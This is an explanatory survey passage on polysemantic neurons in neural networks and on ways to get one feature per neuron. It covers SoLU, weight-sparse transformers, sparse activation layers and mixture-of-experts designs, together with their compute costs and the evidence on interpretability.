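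Their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, works this out for a network trained to reproduce its input. The network has n features, m ≥ n neurons, and an L1 penalty on activity. Each feature starts with small random weights on all neurons. Reducing the error strengthens each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty weakens all of them by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink until each feature has only one neuron left, usually the one where its weight started largest.

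Two features have the same favourite neuron with probability 1/m. If their weights there have the same sign, they interfere, and the neuron soon stops representing at least one of them. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output removes the false signal, as in the example with h = f₁ − f₂, so training does not separate the features. Half of the shared neurons have opposite signs. With about n²/2 pairs of features, the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about n²/(4m).

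Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons agreed with this formula, which predicts about 64 polysemantic neurons at the smallest width and 4 at the largest. Getting the expected number below one would take more than 16,384 neurons, and for a million features it would take 250 billion. A much narrower network is enough if a few polysemantic neurons are tolerable, because the fraction of features that share a neuron is about n/(2m), which is only 5% with ten neurons per feature.

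An important weakness is that the training data never contained two features at once, so sharing a neuron did no harm. A reader of the report predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features appeared independently and not too rarely. Lecomte and colleagues replied that most pairs of unrelated features occur together very rarely in practice, but agreed that someone should test the prediction.

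The experiment also shows that an L1 penalty doesn't reliably prevent features from sharing a neuron. The penalty depends on how active the neurons are, and two features that never occur together cause no more activity when they share a neuron than when each has its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* adds that noise in the neurons can have a similar effect.

Because features come to share a neuron by chance, Lecomte and colleagues suggest a remedy that requires few new neurons. They propose copying only the shared neurons, as in Net2Net, with a little noise, and continuing training in the hope that each copy takes over one feature. They don't test this.

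### Thousands of neurons for 25 clusters

In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) used a network with 4,096 neurons, far more than seem necessary. They generated points from 25 clusters, with 60 numbers per point. The network gets no separate cluster label, but one of the first 25 numbers is close to 1, and its position reveals the cluster. The correct answer depends on a single other number, a different one for each cluster.

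Abedsoltan and colleagues call a neuron specialised if its incoming weights are concentrated on the two numbers that matter for one cluster. They count a specialised neuron as monosemantic if more than half of its squared activation comes from that cluster, which is a much looser standard than a score above 0.999.

| Type of neuron | Neurons in use | Specialised | Specialised and monosemantic |
|---|---|---|---|
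| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 10% |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 36% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 42% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 41% |

The last column is the product of the two average shares that Abedsoltan and colleagues report. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU. ReGLU and SwiGLU are gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. When Abedsoltan and colleagues randomised the directions of the weights, almost no neurons counted as specialised, so training produced this structure.

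With more than 150 neurons available per cluster, about 90% of the ReLU neurons in use still failed even the loose standard. Gated neurons did better, probably because they multiply two factors. A ReLU neuron adds its evidence for the cluster to the value it has to read, so a large value can make it fire in the wrong cluster. In a gated neuron, one factor can be zero outside the right cluster, which makes the output zero whatever the other factor is. The type of neuron seems to matter at least as much as the number of neurons here.

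### Splitting neurons without adding weights

Adding neurons usually adds weights. In Jermyn and colleagues' network, each neuron has 64 incoming and 512 outgoing weights, so going from 512 to 1,024 neurons adds about 295,000 weights and doubles the arithmetic. They tried to avoid this increase by deleting connections at random before training. Deleting even a modest share of them raised the error considerably, and dense networks did better at equal compute.

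Kong and colleagues got the opposite result with a different procedure:

1. Train an ordinary network until it has almost stopped improving.
2. Replace each neuron with two or four copies that have the same bias.
3. Divide the original neuron's inputs among the copies, so that each input goes to only one copy, and set the other incoming weights to zero.
4. Give every copy all the original outgoing weights.
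5. Delete the smallest weights in both layers until the number of nonzero weights is back to its original value.
6. Keep the zeros in place and continue training. The ordinary network gets the same amount of additional training.

Splitting changes the network's outputs, and the training in the last step has to repair this.

The main example in Kong and colleagues' paper has 32 inputs in eight groups of four. The answer is yes if all four inputs in at least one group are on. They treat each group, or clause, as a feature. The original network has 8 neurons and 264 weights. After the copying, it has 16 neurons and 272 weights, so they delete eight weights to get back to 264.

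The ordinary network reached 78.7% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy rose to 99.4% when the split kept each clause's inputs together, and to 88.7% when it divided the inputs at random.

With eight neurons for eight clauses, the original network was large enough to give each clause its own neuron, with four incoming weights and a threshold. That solution is exact and uses only 40 of the 264 weights, but training didn't find it. The split made good solutions easier to find by removing connections that mix clauses. The informed split also used knowledge of the clauses that nobody has for a real network. Even then, each copy could still read the inputs of about four clauses, so the procedure did not force one feature per neuron.

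The reason random splits help is less obvious. Kong and colleagues calculate that splitting each neuron into α copies reduces the number of cases in which a neuron can read two complete clauses by a factor of about α^(2k−1), where k is the number of inputs per clause. For two copies and four inputs, the factor is 128. But random splits also make it less likely that any neuron reads even one complete clause. By their formula, a network needs about 35 neurons before splitting to have a 90% chance that every clause stays intact in at least one neuron. The example has 8, so random splitting must have helped partly in ways that this calculation doesn't capture.

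With 8 neurons, the benefit grew with the number of clauses up to about 16, then levelled off. Splitting each of the 8 neurons in two gives 16, which is too few for each clause to have its own neuron once there are more than 16 clauses. Adler and colleagues had seen accuracy break down on similar tasks when the overlapping codes for the clauses no longer fitted into the network, which seemed to have no other method of solving the task.

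### Image classifiers

Kong and colleagues also tested the procedure on images, whose true features are unknown. The results below are for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. The classifier received each photograph as a list of numbers from CLIP, an existing image model. As a control, they tried random connections that could overlap, so several copies might receive the same input and some inputs might not reach any copy.

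| Neurons before splitting | Ordinary network | Split, overlapping inputs | Split, separate inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 51.0% | 50.9% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 64.8% | 65.8% |
| 16 | 69.7% | 71.8% | 72.8% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.1% | 79.4% |

The gains are large for very narrow networks and almost vanish for wider ones, with similar results on other image sets. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 79.8% with 3 neurons but only from 85.2% to 86.1% with 10. On the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, a five-layer network with 16 neurons per layer improved from 46.9% to 47.0%.

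Kong and colleagues conclude from the control that separating the inputs is essential. The table supports this for 32 neurons or more, where overlapping connections made the network slightly worse than the original. With 4 to 16 neurons, overlapping connections gave most or all of the gain, so much of the improvement seems to have come from the extra width alone.

These tests measure accuracy, not monosemanticity. Kong and colleagues also tried to keep related inputs together by grouping inputs with similar weights, but for the classifiers in the table this did no better than splitting at random. They think their groups probably missed the real features. The results therefore show that a fixed number of weights can work better when spread over more neurons, but they don't show that each new neuron carries one feature.

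The comparison also depends on the budget. Splitting each of 8 neurons in two gave 61.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100, while an ordinary network with 16 neurons, which uses the same dense compute, reached 69.7% in a separate series of runs.

Some chips can skip zeros if exactly two weights in every group of four are zero, and a split with this pattern did almost as well, at 61.7%. This could remove the extra computation from splitting each neuron in two, though Kong and colleagues did not measure speed. They present the method as a proof of concept and have not tried it on transformers.

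### Why the two tests of sparse wiring disagree

Jermyn and colleagues found that random sparse connections hurt, but Kong and colleagues found that they help. Their experiments differ in budget, starting point, pattern of zeros and task.

Jermyn and colleagues compared networks at equal compute, and Kong and colleagues held the number of nonzero weights fixed, but these constraints are probably more similar than they sound. Jermyn and colleagues didn't specify how they counted compute. Removing connections reduces compute only if multiplications by zero aren't counted, and compute is then proportional to the number of nonzero weights.

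Jermyn and colleagues trained their sparse networks from scratch, while Kong and colleagues started from a trained one. This difference doesn't seem decisive either, since Kong and colleagues' networks did best when split early. Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020), in *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?*, also trained wide sparse networks from scratch. Their image classifier kept the same number of weights as it was widened, and up to a certain width it improved about as much as a dense one did.

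The pattern of zeros probably matters more. Jermyn and colleagues deleted connections independently at random, similar to Kong and colleagues' overlapping control. That control did worse than the ordinary network when neurons were not scarce, and Jermyn and colleagues were mainly interested in layers with more neurons than features.

The task may be the most important difference. A clause depends on 4 of the 32 inputs, so a neuron dedicated to it can work better without its connections to the other 28. In the task of Jermyn and colleagues, every feature is spread over all 64 input numbers, and each connection helps a neuron distinguish its feature from the others, so removing half of the neuron's inputs would raise the typical interference by about 40%.

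In principle, a neuron dedicated to one of the 512 features needs only one outgoing weight, to the output for that feature. A network with 512 such neurons and 65 fully connected ones for the small general correction would have about 71,000 nonzero weights. A dense network with that many weights has only 123 neurons, and the error was still falling at that width as neurons were added. If the dedicated neurons work as well with a single outgoing weight, the wide network should have a lower error than a dense network with the same number of nonzero weights.

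Jermyn and colleagues didn't try this pattern. It is easy to specify when each output represents a known feature, but nobody knows which connections to keep in a language model.

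## Language models trained for simpler neurons, and what they cost

A language model's features are unknown, so researchers who want simpler neurons have to change the model's design or training and then check whether the neurons became easier to describe.

### Softmax linear units

In June 2022, three months before *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried a new nonlinear function in the feed-forward layers of transformers. An ordinary neuron's output depends only on its own weighted sum. In the new design, called SoLU, the neurons of a layer compete. The softmax function turns their sums into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest sums, and the layer multiplies each sum by its share:

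SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

If four neurons have sums of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the outputs are nearly the same as the sums. If all four sums are 1, each output is 1/4. A feature spread thinly over many neurons therefore shrinks much more than a feature with its own neuron.

With this change alone, the neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller. Matching an ordinary model's performance would therefore take a model roughly 1.4 to 2 times as large. Elhage and colleagues avoided most of this increase by adding LayerNorm, a step that rescales the outputs of the whole layer to a standard size. With it, SoLU models of up to 50 billion weights performed like ordinary models within 5% of their size.

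They then inspected 60 neurons from each of five SoLU models and each matching ordinary model, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They called a neuron interpretable if they could find, in one or two minutes, a single rule that explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of the neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. One neuron responded to text in the base64 encoding, and three others to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively. In the largest models, with 64 layers, the shares were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons in 60, which could easily be due to chance.

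LayerNorm undoes the competition between neurons. The softmax divides all outputs in a layer by the same total, and LayerNorm cancels any common factor. The result is the same as applying x · eˣ to each neuron separately, with no neuron suppressing another, and then applying LayerNorm. A thinly spread feature shrinks before the LayerNorm and can return to full size after it. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand text examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Many more of its weak activations were unrelated to those words after the LayerNorm than before it. The test was informal and not blinded, but it fits the researchers' suspicion that superposition persisted in small activations.

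They later became more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability too, because a neuron's strongest activations are a poor guide to what it does when it fires weakly. SoLU left the number of neurons unchanged, so the experiment didn't test whether a wider network would have had cleaner neurons.

### Why sparse activity was not enough

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) concluded that training language models to be monosemantic was not viable. They had tried to make neurons fire rarely, and in some models only one neuron could fire at a time. This limit rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

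They explain this with a single neuron that either fires or doesn't. The text has four equally common features, A, B, C and D, which never occur together and each determine the next token. The loss, as in language model training, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for a loss of ¾ · ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for either A or B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron.

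This example has fewer neurons than it needs. With three neurons, one each for A, B and C, the model can recognise D by the absence of any firing, so the loss is zero and every neuron is monosemantic. The example shows that sparse activity can't replace width, but it isn't evidence against a network that is wide enough. Building a language model that is wide enough may not be practical, though. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) cites reports of up to 34 million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024.

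### Few connections, many neurons

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, limited the number of connections instead. They trained transformers on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. A zeroed weight could become nonzero again if a later step made it large enough. Training began with all weights in use, and the number allowed to be nonzero fell steadily over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also kept only about one activation in four.

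Limiting the number of connections in a network should favour neurons dedicated to single concepts. Anything that uses a concept needs ten connections if the concept is spread over ten neurons, but only one if the concept has its own neuron. The theory of shared AND gates suggested the same. Ordinary weight decay instead favours spreading a concept over several neurons.

Extra width helps even though the number of nonzero weights stays fixed. Doubling the width of every layer quadruples the number of possible positions for each nonzero weight, so each position carries about two more bits of information. The wider model can therefore compute more functions, and each neuron has fewer connections on average.

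### Circuits for twenty small tasks

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of neurons and other components, that can do the task alone. The search freezes every component outside the circuit at its average activation. It stops at a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

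Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on ordinary code. Freezing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance on the circuit's task. Making the models sparser shrank their circuits but also made the models less capable. Widening the models without changing the number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the models more capable.

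The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, a part of the transformer that moves information between positions in the text, then copies the type of mark to the end of the string.

Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. It did, and long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability.

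The factor of 16 partly reflects how circuit size was measured. Size is the number of connections, but the search for a circuit deletes whole components. In a dense model, the remaining neurons therefore keep all their connections to one another, including useless ones, while in a sparse model most of these connections were already zero. Circuit size is also only indirect evidence of monosemanticity, because a neuron in a small circuit may have other functions outside it. The main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only 9 of them.

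### Where the cost comes from

These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as comparable dense ones, both to train and to run. An appendix to the paper explains why.

The fastest units on a GPU multiply whole blocks of numbers, up to 128 by 256. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a block of that size contains about 33 nonzero weights, but the GPU fetches and multiplies all 32,768 entries. Other units can handle weights individually at about one sixteenth of the speed, so they should be the better choice when fewer than 6% of the weights are nonzero. In practice, Gao and colleagues found them better only below 1%, presumably because collecting scattered numbers from memory also takes time.

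Special hardware would solve only part of this problem. A chip for scattered weights has to route each weight separately to a multiplier, and the wiring takes up space that a dense design can use for more arithmetic. Gao and colleagues therefore think that weight-sparse models can never match dense ones in operations per second.

The sparsest models may need no more useful arithmetic than a comparable dense model. When only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, ordinary hardware does about 1,000 multiplications for each useful one, because it also multiplies by the zeros. That factor is as large as the upper end of the reported increase in compute.

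Training requires three multiplications of similar size for each weight matrix. The first computes the layer's output, the second passes the error back to the previous layer, and the third computes a gradient for every weight, which indicates how that weight should change. The first two use the sparse matrix and could in principle skip its zeros. The third multiplies two dense matrices, so even if the first two took no compute, training would still take a third of the dense compute. Most of the gradients go unused, but training has to compute them to decide which zeros to bring back. The optimizer, Adam, also stores two running averages for every weight, including the zeros, and training got worse when Gao and colleagues kept only the most important averages.

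They consider these training problems solvable, for instance by waiting many steps between updates to the choice of connections. Other problems come from the current method rather than from sparsity itself. Many neurons die (stop firing altogether), and the procedure doesn't search efficiently for good sets of connections. Starting with all weights in use would also take a lot of compute for a large model, although reducing the number of weights much faster gave similar final losses. In his short post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says that weight sparsity guarantees sparse interactions between features but "comes at a terrible cost".

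Compute is one obstacle to larger models, and interpretability is another. Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still describes this as a challenge. Training on more text improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger, so it doesn't solve the problem.

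### Neurons that still do several jobs

Even in the sparse models, not every neuron carries just one feature. Only some neurons in the circuits respond to one thing throughout the training text. Circuits for harder tasks often spread concepts over several neurons that also have other functions, though much less than dense models do.

Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations. A small amount of superposition within groups of a few neurons may be inherently useful, in which case widening would never remove it completely. Or the models may be too narrow. Their layers have thousands of neurons, while the sparse autoencoders that researchers use to find features in existing models often have millions of units.

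The improvement with width is weak evidence for the second explanation because it concerns circuit size. A stronger test would be to widen a model further, keep the number of nonzero weights the same, and measure how many neurons remain polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues' example also predicts polysemantic neurons as long as there are too few neurons, since these models train on the same loss.

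Some neurons also carry information in how strongly they fire. One component in the bracket-counting task has three levels, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. It seems to represent a single feature that comes in degrees, but explaining it requires describing how strongly it fires as well as when.

### Whether the small circuits are real

In 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the main experiments with three tasks in plain English. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of the tasks, even though the researcher counted components instead of connections. On the third task, predicting question marks, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

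The same researcher then found evidence that the circuits can misrepresent the model even when they are easy to interpret. One test used sentences that should continue with "he" or "she", but counted "is" as correct after a male name and "when" after a female one. There is no reason to expect a model trained on English to contain a circuit for this. The search still found one that was right more than 95% of the time, with about 30 components compared with about 10 for the real task. It must have assembled the circuit from parts that serve other purposes.

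In another test, a sentence mentions two people, and the model has to continue with "him" or "her" to match the first. The search for a circuit used only sentences with one man and one woman. A circuit can solve those by using the first name, or by using the second and choosing the opposite pronoun. When both people had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun a probability of 81% on average. Many of the circuits gave it a probability of almost zero, so they must have used the second name, while the full model did not rely on it. Some components also had different meanings in the circuit and in the full model.

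As the researcher pointed out, these results are about the search method and do not show that sparse training fails to simplify neurons. The tests also set deleted activations to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using averages may give more faithful circuits, but it raised the number of components to around 100 for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name.

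Another researcher replied that the same problem affects other methods. If a search can remove many components at once, it can choose ones whose effects cancel, so a small circuit can be made to produce almost any result. The researcher suggested removing random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the components outside the circuit. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits would not pass the strictest tests. In early experiments, the circuits held up much worse when activations were replaced with random values from real text than when they were replaced with averages.

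### Reading one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They set one weight to zero, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and recorded where its predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short Python function to describe those places, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

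A description is tested by removing the weight everywhere except where the description applies. To pass, this must restore at least 75% of the performance lost when the weight is removed everywhere, while keeping the weight only where the description doesn't apply must restore at most 25%. The description must also apply to no more than half of all positions, which rules out descriptions that cover nearly everything.

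| Model | Nonzero weights that pass on new text | Pass reliably on ten further samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. About six times as many weights pass reliably in the sparse model as in the dense one. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the version of this work at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, gives ranges of 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, which match the less strict column.

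Most nonzero weights still fail in every model. Some may have a clear role that the method can't express, because the Python functions use only nearby tokens and can't refer to meaning. The rates vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the descriptions, but the ranking of the four models stays the same.

A neuron with one meaning can have incoming weights with different roles. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model fires mainly on numbers and has nine nonzero incoming weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found separate descriptions for these weights, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. But their method identifies when a weight matters, not what it computes, so even a full set of descriptions would not fully explain the model.

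### Wider layers with eight active neurons

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) returned to sparse activity in *Sparse Transformer*, with much wider layers. They trained small transformers on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and kept only the outputs of the most active neurons in each feed-forward layer. Their main model has 8,192 neurons per layer, of which at most eight are active on any token. It predicts text about as well as a dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer.

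To score a neuron, GPT-4o-mini described it from its strongest activations and then used the description to predict whether it would fire on other examples. Guessing gives a score of 0.5. The sparse model averaged 0.866, the equally capable dense model 0.605, and a dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer 0.667. Extra width alone helped only a little, and most of the gain came from limiting activity.

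This comparison gives a rough value of 8 for k, the widening factor in the 2022 argument. The figures below follow from the layer sizes, with 256 incoming and 256 outgoing weights per neuron.

| Budget per feed-forward layer | Dense model | Sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Weights | about 520,000 | about 4.2 million |
| Dense compute per token, in operations | about 1 million | about 8.4 million |
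| Compute if only the output side skips inactive neurons | up to 1 million | about 4.2 million |
| Active compute | up to 1 million | about 8,000 |

The last row excludes the computation needed to find the eight neurons. Calculating all 8,192 weighted sums brings the layer's computation to about four times that of the dense layer, even if the model skips everything else.

The estimate of 8 has other limits. A score of 0.866 is not perfect, and the method favours strong activations, so some neurons may still be polysemantic when they fire weakly. Children's stories also probably contain far fewer features than the text that large models learn from.

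Making activity sparser required a fairly mild increase in width. Korznikov and colleagues estimate from 35 models of varying width and activity that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times the width to keep the same loss. But nearly 23% of neurons in the widest of these layers were dead when only eight could fire, so adding neurons eventually became wasteful. When they trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse neurons. This is a concrete case of a dense layer approximating a wider and cleaner one, as hypothesized in the 2022 argument.

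### Attempts to reduce the cost

*Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the weight-sparse models, named two ways around their inefficiency. One was to develop more efficient training methods, and the other was to extract sparse circuits from existing dense models.

Sparse training can be efficient when interpretability is not the goal. According to *When Data Is Scarce* (2026), sparse language models trained repeatedly on a limited amount of text matched the accuracy of dense ones with roughly 8 to 10 times fewer training operations. This doesn't contradict the much higher computing requirements that Gao and colleagues reported, because the sparse models in this study use the sparsity level best for compute, not the one that gives the simplest circuits. The comparison also counts operations, not time on a chip.

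Milder sparsity is also useful for research. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models with 75% of their weights at zero for its main comparisons, as a compromise between readable circuits and other needs. These models keep one weight in four, compared with one in 1,000 in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues. Researchers also insert very wide layers into otherwise narrow transformers to get interpretable units. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* arranges the sparse activations of these layers in a hierarchy to make the layers more efficient.

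In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from a trained dense model and approximate each weight matrix W as a product AB of two sparse matrices. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The method requires less than 1% of the data that comparable trained methods use, and it works even when they replace all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 Small, provided they then fine-tune the nonzero values. However, the new units are linear. They divide up the connections between the original neurons, which stay in place, so the result is easier to analyse but does not have one feature per neuron.

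### How polysemantic ordinary models are

All these methods are worth using only if ordinary neurons are hard to interpret. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire disputed that they are. He had taken part in the 2023 attempt to explain GPT-2 XL's neurons, which succeeded for only 1.7% of them. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), he now estimates from a random sample of 500 that about 70% of the model's neurons have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model, his preliminary estimate is about 90%, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

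The two figures for GPT-2 XL measure different things. The older one required a short description to account for more than half of a neuron's variance, but a neuron with one main meaning may also have minor uses. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in his blog post *I Can See Everything*, where he calls the work important but parts of the reaction to it exaggerated.

Cammarata also reinterprets some classic examples of polysemantic neurons. One neuron in an image model fires for fox faces and the fronts of cars, and he describes it as a detector of pointed objects. It also fires for cat faces and pool tables, but not for a Dobermann's face. If many neurons are like this, they only seem polysemantic because researchers looked for the wrong features, and widening the network would not be the right remedy.

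Even so, the 2022 argument requires more than a main meaning for each neuron. Weak activations made SoLU neurons look cleaner than they were, and they could also hide features here. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that this approach can guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, since a neuron with a harmless main meaning might contribute to something harmful in combination with others.

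## Networks that compute only the neurons they need

In the sparse layers of Korznikov and colleagues, finding the eight active neurons takes far more arithmetic than running them. If a network could skip the search, extra width would add almost no arithmetic. Elhage and colleagues used this idea in 2022 to make the strongest case that monosemanticity could require little extra computation. If a network computes only the neurons that fire, splitting a shared neuron into dedicated ones adds almost no work.

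### Ten features in one neuron or in ten

Suppose ten independent features are each active on 0.1% of inputs and share a neuron that fires whenever any of them is active. All ten are absent on 0.999¹⁰, or 99.004%, of inputs, so the neuron fires on 0.996%. Ten dedicated neurons would each fire on 0.1% of inputs, for a total of 1.0%. Splitting the neuron therefore increases the number of firings by less than half a percent.

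The extra firings come from inputs where at least two of the features are active, about one input in 22,000. These are the inputs where sharing causes interference.

This works only for rare features. If each feature were active on 10% of inputs, the shared neuron would fire on 65% of inputs, while the dedicated neurons together would fire an average of once per input, over 50% more often.

The saving also depends on what the network has to pay for. The figures below assume 1,000 incoming and 1,000 outgoing weights per neuron.

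| Average cost per input | One shared neuron | Ten dedicated neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Operations, if only firing neurons cost anything | 39.8 | 40 |
| Operations, if the network computes every weighted sum | 2,020 | 20,020 |
| Weights in memory | 2,000 | 20,000 |

To achieve the result in the first row, a network must predict which neurons will fire without evaluating them all. Predicting each neuron separately from the same 1,000 inputs doesn't help, because each prediction takes as much arithmetic as the neuron's weighted sum. The network must also fetch its weights in blocks, since chips are slow at collecting scattered numbers. And it must store all ten neurons, even though nine or all ten are inactive on nearly every input.

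### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

Mixture-of-experts models deal with the first two problems by making one forecast for a whole block of neurons. They replace a feed-forward layer with several smaller ones, called experts, and process each token as follows:

1. A router multiplies the token's vector by a small matrix, which gives one score per expert.
2. The router keeps the few highest scores and discards the rest.
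3. A softmax turns the remaining scores into shares.
4. The chosen experts compute all their neurons, and the others compute nothing.
5. The layer multiplies each chosen expert's output by its share and adds up the results.

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* that a mixture-of-experts layer is equivalent to a single wide layer. The wide layer places the neurons of all the experts side by side and multiplies each neuron's output by its expert's routing weight, which is zero for the experts not chosen.

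Elhage and colleagues give the example of neurons for German, which don't need to run on French text. If only a tenth of the neurons need to run on any token, and those neurons are grouped in the same blocks, a model can have ten times as many neurons with a similar amount of computation.

A chess-playing model that Yang and colleagues built shows how much computation a network can save by choosing neurons in blocks. Each layer has eight blocks, called experts, with 2,048 neurons each, and uses two at a time. The router has only about 4,000 weights, compared with 4.2 million in the two chosen experts, so choosing them takes almost no computation. Routing avoids three quarters of the arithmetic because the layer computes only 4,096 of its 16,384 neurons. On average, only about 166 of those 4,096 are active, so most of the remaining arithmetic still goes to inactive neurons.

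Blocks also work badly for features that occur in arbitrary combinations. A text can be German, legal, sarcastic, full of dates, or any mixture of these, and the few experts that the router picks must contain the neurons for every feature present. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* describes a network that avoids superposition by having one expert for every possible combination. With 100 features, five active at a time, that takes about 75 million experts. If the network could switch each neuron on separately, 100 neurons would be enough. A real model has to copy common features into many experts, leave some out, or let features share neurons inside an expert.

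### One neuron per expert

Smaller experts waste less arithmetic but require more routing scores. In PEER, the extreme case, each expert is a single neuron. *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) describes how PEER finds the right neurons among a million. PEER arranges them in a grid of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, with a learned key for each row and column. It compares the first half of the token's vector with the row keys and the second half with the column keys, keeps the few best-matching rows and columns, and searches only the neurons where they cross.

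For a vector of 2,048 numbers, one such search takes about 2 million multiplications, while computing every neuron's weighted sum would take 2 billion. Even with eight searches per token, as in Park and colleagues' example, searching takes less than a hundredth as many multiplications as computing every sum.

This largely solves the search problem but not the storage problem. Each neuron has 4,096 weights, so a layer with a million neurons needs 4.3 billion weights. Park and colleagues calculate that a model with 1.3 billion active weights would need another 103 billion for its experts.

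Using only some experts also reduces the weights a chip has to move from memory to its processors, but this saving shrinks when the chip handles many tokens together. Suppose a layer has 64 experts and each token uses eight. A single token needs one eighth of the weights. But if 32 tokens are routed independently and evenly, they need about 63 of the 64 experts. The chip then has to load nearly all the weights, though it still does only an eighth of the full layer's arithmetic.

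Large models use experts despite these drawbacks. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues suggested that mixtures of experts might have improved capabilities less than expected because superposition already lets ordinary models exploit the rarity of features. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) reports that by 2026 the ten highest-ranked language models with published designs all used experts. This does not show whether their neurons are monosemantic.

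### Less superposition in small expert models

Superposition and experts are both useful because features are rarely active while neurons are often active, so Elhage and colleagues expected expert models to have less superposition. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* tests this by adding experts to their toy networks. Each network passes 100 features through a narrow hidden layer and has to recover them. The dense network has 20 hidden dimensions. The others divide 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts and use four or five dimensions at a time. The networks therefore have the same total number of parameters, apart from the router, but the dense network has at least four times as many active parameters.

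The more experts a network had, the fewer features it represented per dimension. The dense network represented more features than it had dimensions, while the expert networks represented at most about one feature per dimension. The expert networks also had higher error than the dense network at every level of feature sparsity, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. This resembles the effect of an activity penalty.

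The paper concludes that monosemanticity increases as networks become sparser, meaning that they use a smaller share of their experts. But that share hardly changed in this comparison, staying at a quarter or a fifth. A second series varied the share and matched active parameters instead, with two or three features and one active expert. Superposition mostly fell as the number of experts rose, but the additional experts also provided more dimensions, until there were enough for every feature to have its own.

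"Monosemantic" here means free of superposition, which is a looser standard than one feature per neuron. The hidden layers have no nonlinear function, so nothing encourages features to line up with single neurons unless an expert has only one neuron. Even by this standard, the features were far from fully separated. Of 1,000 experts with ten dimensions each, trained from ordinary random weights, 461 had no monosemantic feature and 387 had just one.

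### Single neurons in real language models

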